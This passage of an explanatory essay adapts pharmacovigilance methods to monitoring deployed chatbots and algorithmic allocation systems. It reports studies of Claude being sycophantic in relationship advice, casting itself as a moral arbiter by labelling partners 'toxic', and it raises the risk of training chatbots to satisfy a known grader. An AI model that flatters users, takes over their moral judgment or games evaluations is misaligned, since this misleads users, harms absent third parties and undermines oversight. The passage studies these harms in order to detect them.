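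The method has worked well with health records. In 2005, the US vaccine reporting system received increasing reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, after a new meningitis vaccine. Weekly analysis of health records found no link, and vaccination continued. The same programme found that a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox raised the risk of seizures, which led doctors to give the chickenpox part separately. The method can also work for drugs. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* describes a trial on past records of about eight million insured Americans, in which MaxSPRT found four of five known drug harms and raised no alarm about two harmless pairings.

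Sequential testing guards against chance findings but doesn't correct a biased comparison. Schuemie and colleagues found that correcting for bias changed their results more than correcting for repeated looks at the data did. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out that the test also assumes old data stay the same. Users may report a conversation months later, which would change the earlier data. Vaccine researchers have often waited 12 weeks for records to become more complete, but an AI developer that waited that long might already have replaced the version it was monitoring.

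Gandhi and colleagues think the method suits vaccines because people receive a dose on a known day and most reactions follow soon after. A chatbot's verdict on an absent person is visible on the day of the conversation, so weekly testing could quickly detect an increase in such verdicts. A break-up may follow months later, when it is much harder to know how many break-ups to expect.

### Finding a group that reports too often

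The methods so far detect a faulty version. Harm may instead fall on one group of people who use the same version as everyone else. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) developed a sequential test for this problem in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*. The administrator needs to know each group's share of the people the system affects, but not how many people were harmed.

Suppose people who care for a sick relative make up 10% of benefits claimants. The administrator chooses a factor β, say 2, and tests whether carers make more than 2 × 10% = 20% of the complaints. If they do, either they suffer more harm or they complain more readily. Let b be the most that carers could plausibly exceed the average in the number of complaints they make for each harm. Then

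relative risk of harm ≥ β / b

If carers complain at most 1.25 times as readily as the average claimant, they suffer harm at least 2 / 1.25 = 1.6 times as often. The administrator cannot estimate b from the data, so has to assume a value and defend it.

One version of the test works like a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with £1 and bets that each new complaint will come from a carer. A complaint from a carer multiplies the money by 1.8, and any other complaint multiplies it by 0.8. If carers make exactly 20% of complaints, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1, so the gambler makes no profit on average. The chance of turning £1 into £290 is then at most 1 in 290, however long the betting goes on. With 29 groups and a separate gambler for each, the chance that any of them reaches £290 by luck is at most 29/290, or 10%.

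If carers in fact make 40% of complaints, a typical gambler reaches £290 after about 56 complaints. With 115 groups, the target rises to £1,150, but the gambler reaches it after only about 70 complaints. Checking many groups therefore takes little extra time. The real test also adjusts the size of the bet as complaints arrive.

Dai and colleagues ran their tests on past reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex. The betting test with β = 2 flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021. Across three types of test and three values of β, the number of reports needed to flag this group ranged from 34 to 111. The researchers knew in hindsight to look for myocarditis.

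They also simulated complaints about mortgage refusals, using real US data from 2019 in which some groups had higher refusal rates among applicants with healthy finances. With 115 groups, the betting test usually needed several hundred complaints at β = 1.2 and several thousand at β = 1.8. The groups it found did have higher refusal rates. But when people with poor finances complained most, the fastest of the three tests did badly at one setting, where the groups it picked out were refused only 5% more often than average.

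If two groups suffer equally, the test will usually detect the larger one first. Under the researchers' worst-case formula for one of the slower tests, detecting a group a tenth of the size could take about a hundred times as many reports. It might therefore take a long time to raise an alarm about a chatbot that treats a small religious minority badly. Hammad and colleagues are sceptical of subgroup signals in general, because men and women differ in how often they seek medical care and report problems. The factor b is meant to allow for such differences, but it must be large enough to do so.

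The method fits a benefits office better than a chatbot because the office knows roughly who its claimants are. A chatbot's developer may not know its users' sex or age, and does not know how many men like Marc those users discuss.

### Judging the cause of a single case

Once reviewers have a signal, they assess whether the product caused the harm in each case. Many use a scale that the World Health Organization (WHO) developed with the Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC), the Swedish organisation that runs the WHO's database. The middle column below follows *Adverse Reaction Reporting*, a page of definitions from Medsafe, New Zealand's medicines regulator. The last column gives a hypothetical version of Dana's case that would earn each rating.

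| Rating | For a medicine | For Dana's decision to leave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Certain | The timing fits, nothing else explains the event, and it stops when the patient stops the drug and returns if the patient restarts it | Nobody could run the test |
| Probable | The timing fits, another cause is unlikely, and the patient improves after stopping | She had no thought of leaving before the chat, and moved back once she learned what the chatbot had failed to ask |
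| Possible | The timing fits, but an illness or another drug could explain the event | They had argued all winter and a friend had told her to go |
| Unlikely | The timing makes the drug an improbable cause | She had signed the lease on a new flat the week before |
| Unclassified | Reviewers need more data | She has not yet answered their questions |
| Unclassifiable | The data are inadequate or contradictory, and nobody can get more | She deleted the chat and cannot remember it |

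Even for medicines, the ratings depend partly on who gives them. In *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods* (Mouton, Mehta and colleagues, 2017), experienced reviewers in South Africa rated 48 cases, two reviewers to a case. The two gave the same rating in 34 cases, with a kappa of 0.61. With a newer method, which uses a flowchart of fixed questions, they agreed in only 22 cases, with a kappa of 0.27. Reviewers got stuck when, for example, the patient had died or two drugs had acted together. A flowchart for moral advice would have to account for several influences in nearly every case.

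For a series of similar cases, Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Clinical assessment* recommends the criteria of the statistician Austin Bradford Hill. These include whether different observers find the same thing, whether the cause comes before the effect, and whether more exposure brings more harm. Thirty reports of people leaving their partners after similar verdicts would be better evidence than Dana's alone, particularly if users who discussed their quarrels longest were the most likely to leave.

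### Replaying the conversation

A developer can replay a conversation on the stored model version as often as it likes without harming anybody, whereas doctors seldom restart a drug that has nearly killed someone.

The replay has to include everything the chatbot had access to, such as saved memories, search results and the date. Dai and colleagues note in their later paper on pooled reports that some reports will not contain enough information to reproduce the problem, for example because the transcript is missing. A developer can fill many of these gaps from its own records, if it has kept them, but an outside investigator usually cannot.

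Long conversations are harder to replay. Dana's third message answered the chatbot's second reply, so it may not make sense if the replay produces a different one. The developer can avoid this by keeping the original conversation up to a chosen point and generating only the next reply. The developer can also give that same opening to a newer version of the chatbot, as Anthropic has done in stress tests built on past conversations.

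Chatbots vary their wording at random, so one replay proves little. In Dana's case, removing the old note about Marc cut the harsh verdicts from 17 in 20 replays to 9 in 20. If the note had no effect, a gap that large would arise about 2% of the time. But the true gap could be from 13 to 67 percentage points. With 2,000 replays with the note, 2,000 without it, and the same rates, the range would narrow to between 37 and 43 points.

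Replay also helps explain a rise in reports. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes separate tests for whether the cases reaching a medical AI system have changed and whether the system has become less accurate. The second test requires correct answers for comparison, which moral questions often lack. A developer can instead run April's conversations through both the April and May versions of the model. Any difference in how often they judge an absent person must come from the model, because the conversations are identical.

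For a system that makes decisions, replay can come close to establishing what caused a harm. Suppose a benefits office investigates every claimant whose fraud score is above a cut-off, and one investigation leads it to stop a claimant's payments. If an engineer removes the entry for a late form, reruns the system, and the score falls below the cut-off, that entry led to the investigation and the stopped payments. Replay cannot do this for advice, because the user chooses whether to follow it.

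### Removing components one at a time

The developer can extend the ablation study from the old note to other components, such as a line in the system prompt that tells the chatbot to be supportive. Balendran and colleagues count the people who interpret the output as components to examine, since a caseworker may misread a score the software calculated correctly. They also suggest that a developer may need to retrain or redesign the system afterwards, and should check that the change has not made it worse elsewhere.

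Removing one component at a time can miss the cause when two components each produce the same behavior. Suppose the system prompt includes a line instructing the chatbot to be supportive, and the chatbot has also learned in training to agree with users. Either is enough to make it side with Dana, so removing only the line or only retraining the model won't change its answer. Investigators would have to do both to find the cause.

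Components that are harmless separately can also do harm together, as OpenAI found with the GPT-4o update, so the developer has to test them in combination. Five components that can be switched on or off give 2⁵ = 32 combinations, or 6,400 replays if each combination is replayed 200 times. That is feasible for a prompt or a memory feature, but less so for training changes, because each combination needs its own trained model.

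### Comparing users during a staggered rollout

To learn what people do after receiving advice, a developer has to compare users. It can often do this because it releases an update to some users before others and knows the dates. Suppose half its users get version B on 1 May and the rest on 1 June. The developer asks users who discussed a partner in the first days of April or May whether they had separated by the end of the same month.

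| | Separated in April | Separated in May | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Version B from 1 May | 2.0% | 2.6% | +0.6 points |
| Version B from 1 June | 2.1% | 2.2% | +0.1 points |

Separations rose by 0.6 points in the early group, which had version B, and by 0.1 points among people who did not yet have it, perhaps because of the time of year. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives an estimated effect of 0.5 points for version B.

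The subtraction works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. If paying customers get updates first, or Americans before Europeans, something other than the update may affect only one group. The developer can largely avoid this by choosing the early group at random, which turns the rollout into an experiment. It would then need about 14,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2.1% to 2.6%. If it also has to subtract the April figures, it needs about twice as many people in each group in each month.

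The comparison works only until 1 June, when the late group also gets version B, so a harm that takes six months to develop will appear in both groups. The developer could delay the second release, but it may not want to keep millions of people on an old version for half a year. People who have separated may also be more or less willing than others to answer the developer's questions. The comparison finds a harm only if the developer asks about it, so asking about separations would not reveal that version B was persuading people to stay with violent partners.

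Replay and staggered rollout therefore work best together. Replay could show that version B judges absent people more often because of its memory feature, and the rollout could show that more couples separate when people use version B. Neither would establish whether version B caused Dana's separation. If separations rose from 2.1% to 2.6%, and version B prevented none, then about one in five of the separations among its users would not have happened without it. Hers might be one of them, but a reviewer would still have to rate version B as a "possible" cause.

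## Monitoring the conversations of deployed chatbots

A developer can also search its users' conversations for harm without waiting for anyone to complain. The best-known system for this kind of active surveillance in medicine is the FDA's Sentinel, which grew out of a 2007 law passed three years after the withdrawal of rofecoxib. Insurers and health systems keep the health records they collected, but they all arrange them in the same format. The FDA sends them all the same program, which might count how many people started a certain drug and how many of them went into hospital with bleeding in the next three months. The organisations return only the totals.

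In an early search of health records, the FDA checked dabigatran, a blood thinner it had approved in 2010. Doctors had reported far more serious bleeding with dabigatran than with the older drug warfarin. But they had known for decades that warfarin causes bleeding, and many may have stopped reporting it. In the records, people starting dabigatran did not bleed more often than people starting warfarin. A later FDA study of older patients, which adjusted for differences between the two groups, found more bleeding in the stomach and intestines with dabigatran but fewer strokes and deaths.

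Chatbot developers have logs of users' conversations. The logs include people like Dana, who may have liked the advice and never thought of reporting it. Unlike reports, they also give the total number of conversations, which is needed to calculate how often problems occur. But the logs belong to the company that made the product, and they don't cover what happens after the conversation ends.

### How Clio works

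People send popular chatbots millions of messages a day, many of them private, so a developer's staff could not read them all and probably should not try. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has AI models read them instead. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes the software, which the company now calls Anthropic Insights.

To group conversations, an analyst first chooses a question, such as what the user is asking for. A model answers it for each conversation in a line or two, leaving out names and other private details. One answer might be "user asks whether a partner's behaviour during a quarrel is acceptable". The software turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups similar lists using k-means. It places a chosen number of centres among the lists, assigns each list to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members,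 and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

Another model then writes a title and a short description for each group. The software discards groups with too few users or conversations, and another model removes any description that still contains private information. The analyst sees only titles, descriptions and counts, and can move from a few dozen broad topics down to thousands of narrow ones.

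To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Sorting conversations by topic is easier than judging whether an answer was fair to someone like Marc, so we can't infer from the 94% how well a model would judge fairness.

Analysts can find patterns they did not know to look for. Anthropic used Clio to find a network of automated accounts producing spam, a pattern that is hard to see in any one conversation. An analyst might similarly notice a new group of conversations in which husbands plan to test their wives' loyalty.

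### Personal guidance from Claude

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) is the closest thing so far to a safety study of a chatbot's everyday advice. The researchers randomly sampled 1 million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. A model then identified roughly 38,000 (6%) in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Three-quarters of these concerned health, careers, relationships or money.

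Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each conversation for sycophancy by checking whether Claude was willing to disagree, kept its position under pressure, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of all conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. A common fault, as in Dana's case, was agreeing that somebody was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account. Claude also helped people read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness because they had asked it to.

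Relationships made up 12% of the 38,000 guidance conversations, and about 1,100 conversations contained sycophantic relationship advice. These were a third of all the sycophantic conversations in the study, so Anthropic worked on relationships first, even though the rate of sycophancy was higher for spirituality.

Users pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations with Claude, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where users pushed back and 9% of those where they did not. If Claude had asked Dana about the keys and she had answered with five more stories about Marc's temper, Claude might well have given in.

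The researchers listed the ways people push back, such as criticising Claude's first answer or adding a lot of one-sided detail, and wrote artificial conversations that used them. During training, Claude gave two answers to each conversation, and a separate copy of Claude graded the answers against Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave.

To test the result, the researchers took real conversations that users had shared through the feedback button and in which older versions had flattered the user. They gave the new model the first part of each conversation as though it had written the earlier replies itself. Models tend to stay consistent, so this made it harder for the new one to stop flattering the user. In relationship advice, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. It also improved in areas that the new training had not covered.

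Anthropic warns that it cannot say how much of the improvement came from the new training, because much else changes from one model to the next. The choice of test conversations may also have helped the new model: if Opus 4.6 itself had gone wrong in some of them, those would be harder for Opus 4.6 than for its successor. The halved rate also comes from a deliberately difficult test, so to find out whether ordinary users now get less flattery, Anthropic would have to grade a new random sample in the same way as the old one.

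### When users hand over their moral judgment

*Who's in Charge?*, by researchers at Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group, studied what users give up as well as what the chatbot does. It used Clio to analyze about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. Among other things, it looked for "value judgment distortion potential", which arises when a user delegates moral judgments to the chatbot, whose values may then replace the user's own.

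The study uses the word "potential" because a conversation rarely reveals what someone truly values, or whether the chatbot changed those values. The rates in the table come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Level | What happens in the conversation | Share of conversations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mild | The user sometimes asks for Claude's opinion on values but keeps the final say | 1 in 70 |
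| Moderate | The user regularly asks Claude to judge right and wrong, for example "tell me if I'm a good person" | 1 in 210 |
| Severe | The user leaves moral judgment to Claude, for example "I only trust your ethical guidance" | 1 in 2,100 |

At this rate, a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations would have about 48,000 severe cases a day. The problem is more common in conversations about personal subjects. Counting distorted beliefs and delegated actions as well as value judgments, the researchers found moderate or severe potential in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those about software.

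The levels measure how much judgment the user hands over, not whether the advice was right or how much damage it did. A grader might rate Dana's conversation as mild because she asked one question on one evening, although she moved out four days later. Someone who asks Claude every day whether she is a good person would get a higher rating, even if she comes to no harm.

In one group of severe cases, Claude acted as what the researchers call a moral arbiter in people's love lives. It labelled partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave or block them. These conversations ran from 15 exchanges to more than 200, and users kept asking questions such as "am I wrong" and "does he love me". In another group, Claude judged neighbours, relatives and business rivals, and sometimes divided the blame between them in percentages. Users nearly always asked for these verdicts and seldom argued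 with them.

To look further back, the researchers graded more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which Anthropic keeps for longer than other conversations. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion of any kind increased between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Anthropic had released two new models shortly before that rise, but the increase continued gradually for months, so the release cannot fully explain it. A shift towards personal topics cannot fully explain it either, because the rate also rose within those topics.

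People may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot, or different people may have begun to use the rating buttons. The change may also be statistical. As models make fewer plain mistakes, users send fewer ratings about mistakes, and personal conversations make up a larger share of the remaining ratings. The same effect would raise version B's PRR if the developer fixed a billing error.

Users approved of these conversations more often than average, except when they had acted on Claude's words and then regretted it. The researchers also tested a preference model, which learns from people's ratings and scores a chatbot's answers during training. On 360 artificial prompts, its scores neither favored nor penalized answers that took over the user's judgment, so a developer can't rely on such scores to remove the fault.

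### Other studies of chat logs

Anthropic has also used its logs to answer narrower questions. *Values in the Wild* (2025) catalogued the values that earlier Claude models expressed in real conversations. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations and found that only about 0.01% of those in the United States included a request for advice on how to vote. Jason Phang and colleagues (2025) used a similar method to study emotional conversations with ChatGPT and combined the results with those of a randomised trial.

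Researchers outside the companies have much less data. Yeh An-ting (2026), writing for Taiwan's Sun Media, describes the AI Observatory, which has pooled 24,521 conversations from seven datasets. The conversations involve about 5,000 users and 52 models from several companies, so researchers can compare products, which they cannot do with Anthropic's studies. But if severe value judgment distortion is as common in these conversations as it was on Claude, the collection would contain about 12 cases, too few to compare companies or models.

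### Why most flagged conversations may be false alarms

The rarer a fault is, the more false alarms a developer gets for each true case. Suppose a serious fault occurs in 1 of every 1,000 conversations. An AI grader flags 90% of the conversations that contain the fault, which is its sensitivity, and correctly passes 99% of those that do not, which is its specificity. In a million conversations, the results would be:

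| | Fault present | Fault absent | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 flagged conversations, or about 8%, contain the fault. In general, if the fault occurs at rate p,

share of flags that are correct = (sensitivity × p) / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

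| How common the fault is | Share of flags that are correct |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 4, like sycophancy in relationship advice | 97% |
| 1 in 100 | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 2,100, like severe value judgment distortion | 4% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% |

A developer can therefore trust this grader much more if it first narrows the search to conversations where the fault is common, such as those about quarrels with a partner. The developer can also pass the flagged conversations to a second grader. If that grader is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently, 810 true cases and about 100 false alarms remain, so 89% of the flags are correct. But the developer then misses 190 of the 1,000 true cases instead of 100. Two versions of the same model will probably make many of the same mistakes, which would make the second check less useful.

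False alarms also distort the estimated rate. The grader flagged 1.089% of the conversations, nearly 11 times the true rate of 0.1%. A developer can correct for this if it knows how accurate the grader is:

true rate = (flagged rate − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.01089 − 0.01) / 0.89 = 0.001

But the correction is sensitive to small errors in the specificity. If the developer believes the specificity is 99.1% when it is really 99%, the formula gives a rate of 0.21%, twice the true rate. To measure the specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point, people would have to read about 38,000 harmless conversations.

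*Who's in Charge?* checked its grader against one person's ratings of 50 conversations. The grader chose the same level 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. It rated only 1 in 2,100 conversations as severe, counting both correct and mistaken ratings, so its specificity for severe cases must be far higher than 99%. But a sample of 50 is too small to establish what share of the severe ratings were correct.

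The analysis could also miss cases because a cheaper model first discarded conversations that seemed irrelevant, which cut the 1.5 million to about 110,000. In a test on other conversations, this model wrongly discarded 12% of those with moderate or severe potential for distortion.

An imperfect grader is more useful for detecting change. If the true rate in the example doubled to 2 in 1,000, the number of flags per million conversations would rise from 10,890 to 11,780. Chance alone would hardly ever produce a rise that large, so a developer could notice a harmful update within days, even though most of the flags were wrong. The developer would have to use the same grader throughout and check that the new version's style had not caused the extra flags.

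### Graders with moral views of their own

An AI grader of moral advice applies standards it has learned, and these can bias its grades. The models in van Nuenen's study favoured reassurance and talking things through. A grader with the same preference might mark "you should leave him" as flattery and "have you told him how you feel?" as balanced, even when the partner is dangerous.

Some of the 38% rate for spirituality could also reflect the grader's own view. If a woman writes that her late mother has sent her a sign, the grader may expect Claude to question this, whereas a priest or a tactful friend might let it pass. The disempowerment study also starts from a moral view, that people must discover their values for themselves. Someone who believes in following a religious teacher might disagree, though the researchers say that deferring to others is not a problem in itself.

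The guidance study also used one copy of Claude to score the practice answers during training and another Claude model to grade the results. The new version may therefore have partly learned to give answers that Claude models score highly, and any flaws that all the models miss would not show up in the figures.

Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that Clio's written descriptions of groups of conversations sometimes give the worst interpretation, partly because its instructions slightly favour groups that clearly describe harmful behaviour. A model that has to name a problem in every conversation will name one even when nothing went wrong, so the appendix recommends always letting the model answer "nothing notable". The descriptions of Claude as a moral arbiter are therefore good evidence that such conversations happen, but weaker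 evidence of how extreme they typically are.

A developer could reduce these problems by using graders from several companies and publishing the rate that each one finds. It could also show each grader the same quarrel twice, the second time with the sexes reversed, to test whether the grader treats men and women differently. People with different moral outlooks should read a sample too. They would need users' permission, and Anthropic's staff checked some gradings using conversations that users had chosen to share. But users who share conversations through a feedback button may not be typical, and the people they complain about in those conversations have no say in the sharing.

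### What happened after the conversation

Sentinel can link a drug to a harm because its records include both prescriptions and hospital stays. Chat logs are more like a pharmacy's sales records, which show what a customer bought but not whether they took it or got better.

Occasionally a user comes back and tells the chatbot what happened. The disempowerment study found signs of this in a few hundred of its 1.5 million conversations. Typically, the person had sent a message that Claude drafted and then regretted it, and some wrote, "It wasn't me." The study found nobody who disowned a moral judgment, but it could detect this only if the person said so in the same conversation. Dana, for example, would have had to reopen the chat after moving out and say she had been wrong about Marc. The study also examined each conversation separately, so it could not follow one person from a first complaint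 to a divorce.

In the guidance study, 22% of people mentioned that they had looked for support elsewhere, such as from a friend or a professional. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot tell from the transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind, and suggests interviewing people some time after they receive advice. If the company interviewed some people whose conversations the grader had flagged and some whose conversations had passed, it could also learn whether the flags predict harm. If both groups fared equally well, the grader would be measuring something that does not matter much to users.

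Interviews with users would still leave out the people those users asked the chatbot about. The logs probably contain more about Marc than any other record the developer has, but all of it comes from Dana.

### Privacy

Logs of moral advice are among the most sensitive records a company can hold, because people describe affairs, debts and family violence in them. They also describe other people, who have not consented. Tamkin and colleagues checked an analysis of 5,000 conversations and found no private information in the final output. In 2026, Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from results it was about to publish, and they could not identify anyone.

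In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of the software on artificial medical conversations and concluded that its layers of protection are not enough. They want formal privacy guarantees, which put a mathematical limit on what anyone can learn about one person. Tamkin and colleagues say such guarantees are hard to apply to written descriptions.

Protecting privacy can also hide rare harms. If the software discards groups of fewer than 50 conversations, a new harm that occurs once in every 100,000 conversations would appear about 10 times in a sample of 1 million, and the analyst would never see those cases as a group. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group size substantially in future studies for outsiders. Developers therefore still need individual reports to discover rare harms, and can then write a specific question to search the logs for more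 cases.

### Access for outsiders

A chatbot's manufacturer owns the records of its conversations, chooses what to study and decides which results to publish. The FDA, by contrast, does not rely on a drug's manufacturer to search Sentinel for harms from that drug. In *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, Guo quotes Anka Reuel, who helps lead the AI Observatory, on the chatbot companies' figures: "There is no independent source to corroborate it."

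Anthropic has published unflattering results, such as the 25% rate of sycophancy in relationship advice. This is a reason to take its studies seriously, but outsiders cannot know what it studied and did not publish. Most of its competitors have published less about the advice their chatbots give.

In spring 2026, Anthropic let researchers from Stanford University, the University of Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, use its software for their own studies. Anthropic says each group analysed about 250,000 conversations without seeing any of them. The company could review the work only for users' privacy, its own confidential information, accuracy, and details that might help people break its rules. The researchers were free to publish findings that embarrassed it. Stanford's group found that in more than half of conversations, people delegated work to Claude that affects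 others or is hard to undo.

The terms were generous, but Anthropic chose outside groups it already knew and made the final decision about what data to share. It withheld or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups of conversations in each study. None of the three projects was specifically about moral advice.

Anthropic's own staff refine their questions over weeks, but the outsiders in the pilot could not do this on Claude's data because each attempt would have needed another privacy review. They practised on a public collection of conversations instead. Some questions that worked well there gave misleading results on Claude's data, and nobody could read the conversations to find out why. Anthropic removed one set of Oxford's results because it strongly suspected that a badly worded question had distorted them. It describes the programme as slow and expensive.

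*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) argues that governments should collect information about deployed AI systems, including what people use them for, such as therapy or sorting job applications. Governments could start by asking companies for this information, as Britain's statistics office receives combined figures from payment companies, and require it by law if that failed. The paper also argues that governments should fund independent researchers and give them access to data that companies do not publish.

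The proposal raises several difficulties, many of which Stein and colleagues list themselves. Users expect their conversations to stay private. Somebody has to pay, and industry-funded monitoring can be poor. Details of misuse might teach others how to do it. Figures on who uses a product, and for what, could also help its competitors. Companies have raised this last concern about other kinds of outside scrutiny. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets.

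In *We Need Google Trends for AI*, Marsh (2026) makes the more modest proposal of publishing only how often people ask about each subject, much as Google Trends charts the popularity of search terms. He points out that outsiders can already test a chatbot's answers but do not know which questions people ask. Suppose they find that a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 1% of tests about a violent partner. If people ask it such questions 500,000 times a week, it probably gives dangerous advice about 5,000 times a week. This estimate is reliable only if the test questions resemble what frightened people actually write.

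A regulator could also copy Sentinel's design. The regulator would write a question and instructions for a grader, and every large developer would run them on its own logs and report only totals. *Who's in Charge?* publishes its grading instructions so that other companies can make the same measurements. The regulator could limit its questions to faults in the process.

If companies knew the grader's instructions, they would have reason to train their chatbots to satisfy it, so the regulator would need to keep some of its questions secret until it used them. Inspectors would also have to confirm that each company had searched a fair sample of its logs. The more serious danger is that a government with this power could ask other questions, such as how many people in a town want to leave their religion or avoid military service. An independent committee could approve each question and publish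 it afterwards, but this would protect people only in countries where the committee can refuse the government.

Even then, the regulator would learn nothing about what open-weight models tell people who run them on their own computers, because no company logs those conversations.

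## Audits of systems that rank or select people

An organisation that ranks people for something scarce usually records who was on the list, whom the system chose, and often what happened to them afterwards. An auditor can use these records to measure harm, as doctors use a patient registry, which tracks everyone with a certain disease or treatment. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary of CUSUM Monitoring of Outcomes Following Liver Transplantation* describes a monthly check that compares deaths within 90 days of a liver transplant at each UK hospital with the number expected. This check would reveal a surgical team's worsening results but not an unfair ranking, because it covers only patients who received a liver. To judge the ranking, an auditor also has to follow the patients who are still waiting.

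### How the UK ranks patients for a liver

Until March 2018, livers went to transplant centres by region, and doctors there chose patients by need. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, then began offering many livers to named patients on a national list. Its *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) sets out the current rules. The most urgent patients come first. For most other adults, a computer calculates a Transplant Benefit Score each time a liver becomes available, using 16 facts about the patient, such as age, blood test results and tumour size, and six about the donor.

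One statistical model predicts how long the patient would live without a transplant, and another predicts how long the patient would live with this particular liver. The score is the difference:

score = expected days alive with this liver − expected days alive without a transplant

The patient with the highest score gets the first offer. The computer randomly sets aside about one in ten livers for patients with conditions such as unbearable itching, whom it ranks by waiting time instead of by score. Livers from donors who died after their hearts stopped go to transplant centres, which choose the patient themselves.

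A working group recommended this approach in 2014, after looking for the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from registration. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues) describes how the developers simulated the approach on patients whose records they had not used to build the models.

### Which years of life count

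Both models add up the patient's chance of being alive on each day of the next five years, so they do not count survival beyond that period.

Suppose a woman of 30 would live about 2.4 years without a transplant and 40 years with one, while a man of 65 would live about 0.7 years without one and 12 years with one. A transplant would add 37.6 years to her life and 11.3 to his. But the score counts only the first five years, and its estimate for each of them with a transplant is about 4.4 years, since a few patients die early. Her benefit is 4.4 − 2.4 = 2.0 years and his is 4.4 − 0.7 = 3.7 years, so he gets the liver.

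The developers chose five years because they had the data for it, according to Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* But the choice also has a moral effect, and data can't settle whether it is right. Someone could defend it by saying that the man will probably die within the year, whereas the woman has time to receive another offer. Someone else could reply that she stands to lose most of an adult life.

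The cap also makes the score worse at its intended purpose. About 85% of patients survive five years after a transplant, so predicted survival with a new liver is similar for most groups. As Narayanan and colleagues point out, the score therefore mostly measures how soon patients would die without one.

### What later analyses found

In 2024, researchers modelled the score using the records of 1,808 patients assessed at the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh. The older and younger groups had equally severe liver disease by the usual measures.

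| Median prediction | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Days alive without a transplant, out of five years | 861 | 263 |
| Days alive with a transplant, out of five years | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

Some older patients could score high enough for a likely liver offer while their disease was still too mild to qualify for the waiting list, whereas many younger patients had to be extremely ill to score as high. These are modelled scores, not actual offers, but waiting times also suggest that younger patients were at a disadvantage. TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm following longer waits* cites BBC figures that people aged 26 to 39 waited about 40 days longer than those over 60 before the scheme, and more than 200 days longer under it.

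The score also put patients with liver cancer at a disadvantage. It used separate models for people with and without cancer, built from different groups of patients. Changing only "no cancer" to "cancer" in a patient's record raised the predicted survival without a transplant, so the patient seemed to need a liver less. Narayanan and colleagues quote the finding that in the scheme's first three years, excluding a suspension during the pandemic, patients with cancer "were rarely allocated livers by the TBS model".

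Neither pattern is obvious from the overall results, because a system can reduce deaths overall and still make one group wait much longer. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, an audit from October 2025, reports that between 6% and 12% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant in their first year on the list, depending on the year they joined, compared with 10 to 11% before the scheme. Survival one year after a transplant did not change significantly. Other follow-up studies found that the scheme saved more lives than the old one.

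### How long it took to change the score

In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group warned that the five-year cap would underestimate the benefit to younger people, and that a long wait could also deprive them of a career or a family. Narayanan and colleagues say it is unclear why nobody acted on the warning.

The scheme's monitoring committee noticed fairly soon that cancer patients were receiving few offers. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a paper from May 2020, records that in November 2019, 20 months after the launch, the service's liver advisory group agreed to review the problem. The score still relied on data from patients who had joined the list between 2006 and 2012. When statisticians recalculated it with newer data, the results for patients without cancer did not match doctors' judgment, so more analysis followed. The corrected score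 came into use in October 2022. Seven months later, the service stopped counting one of its factors, whether a patient was in hospital.

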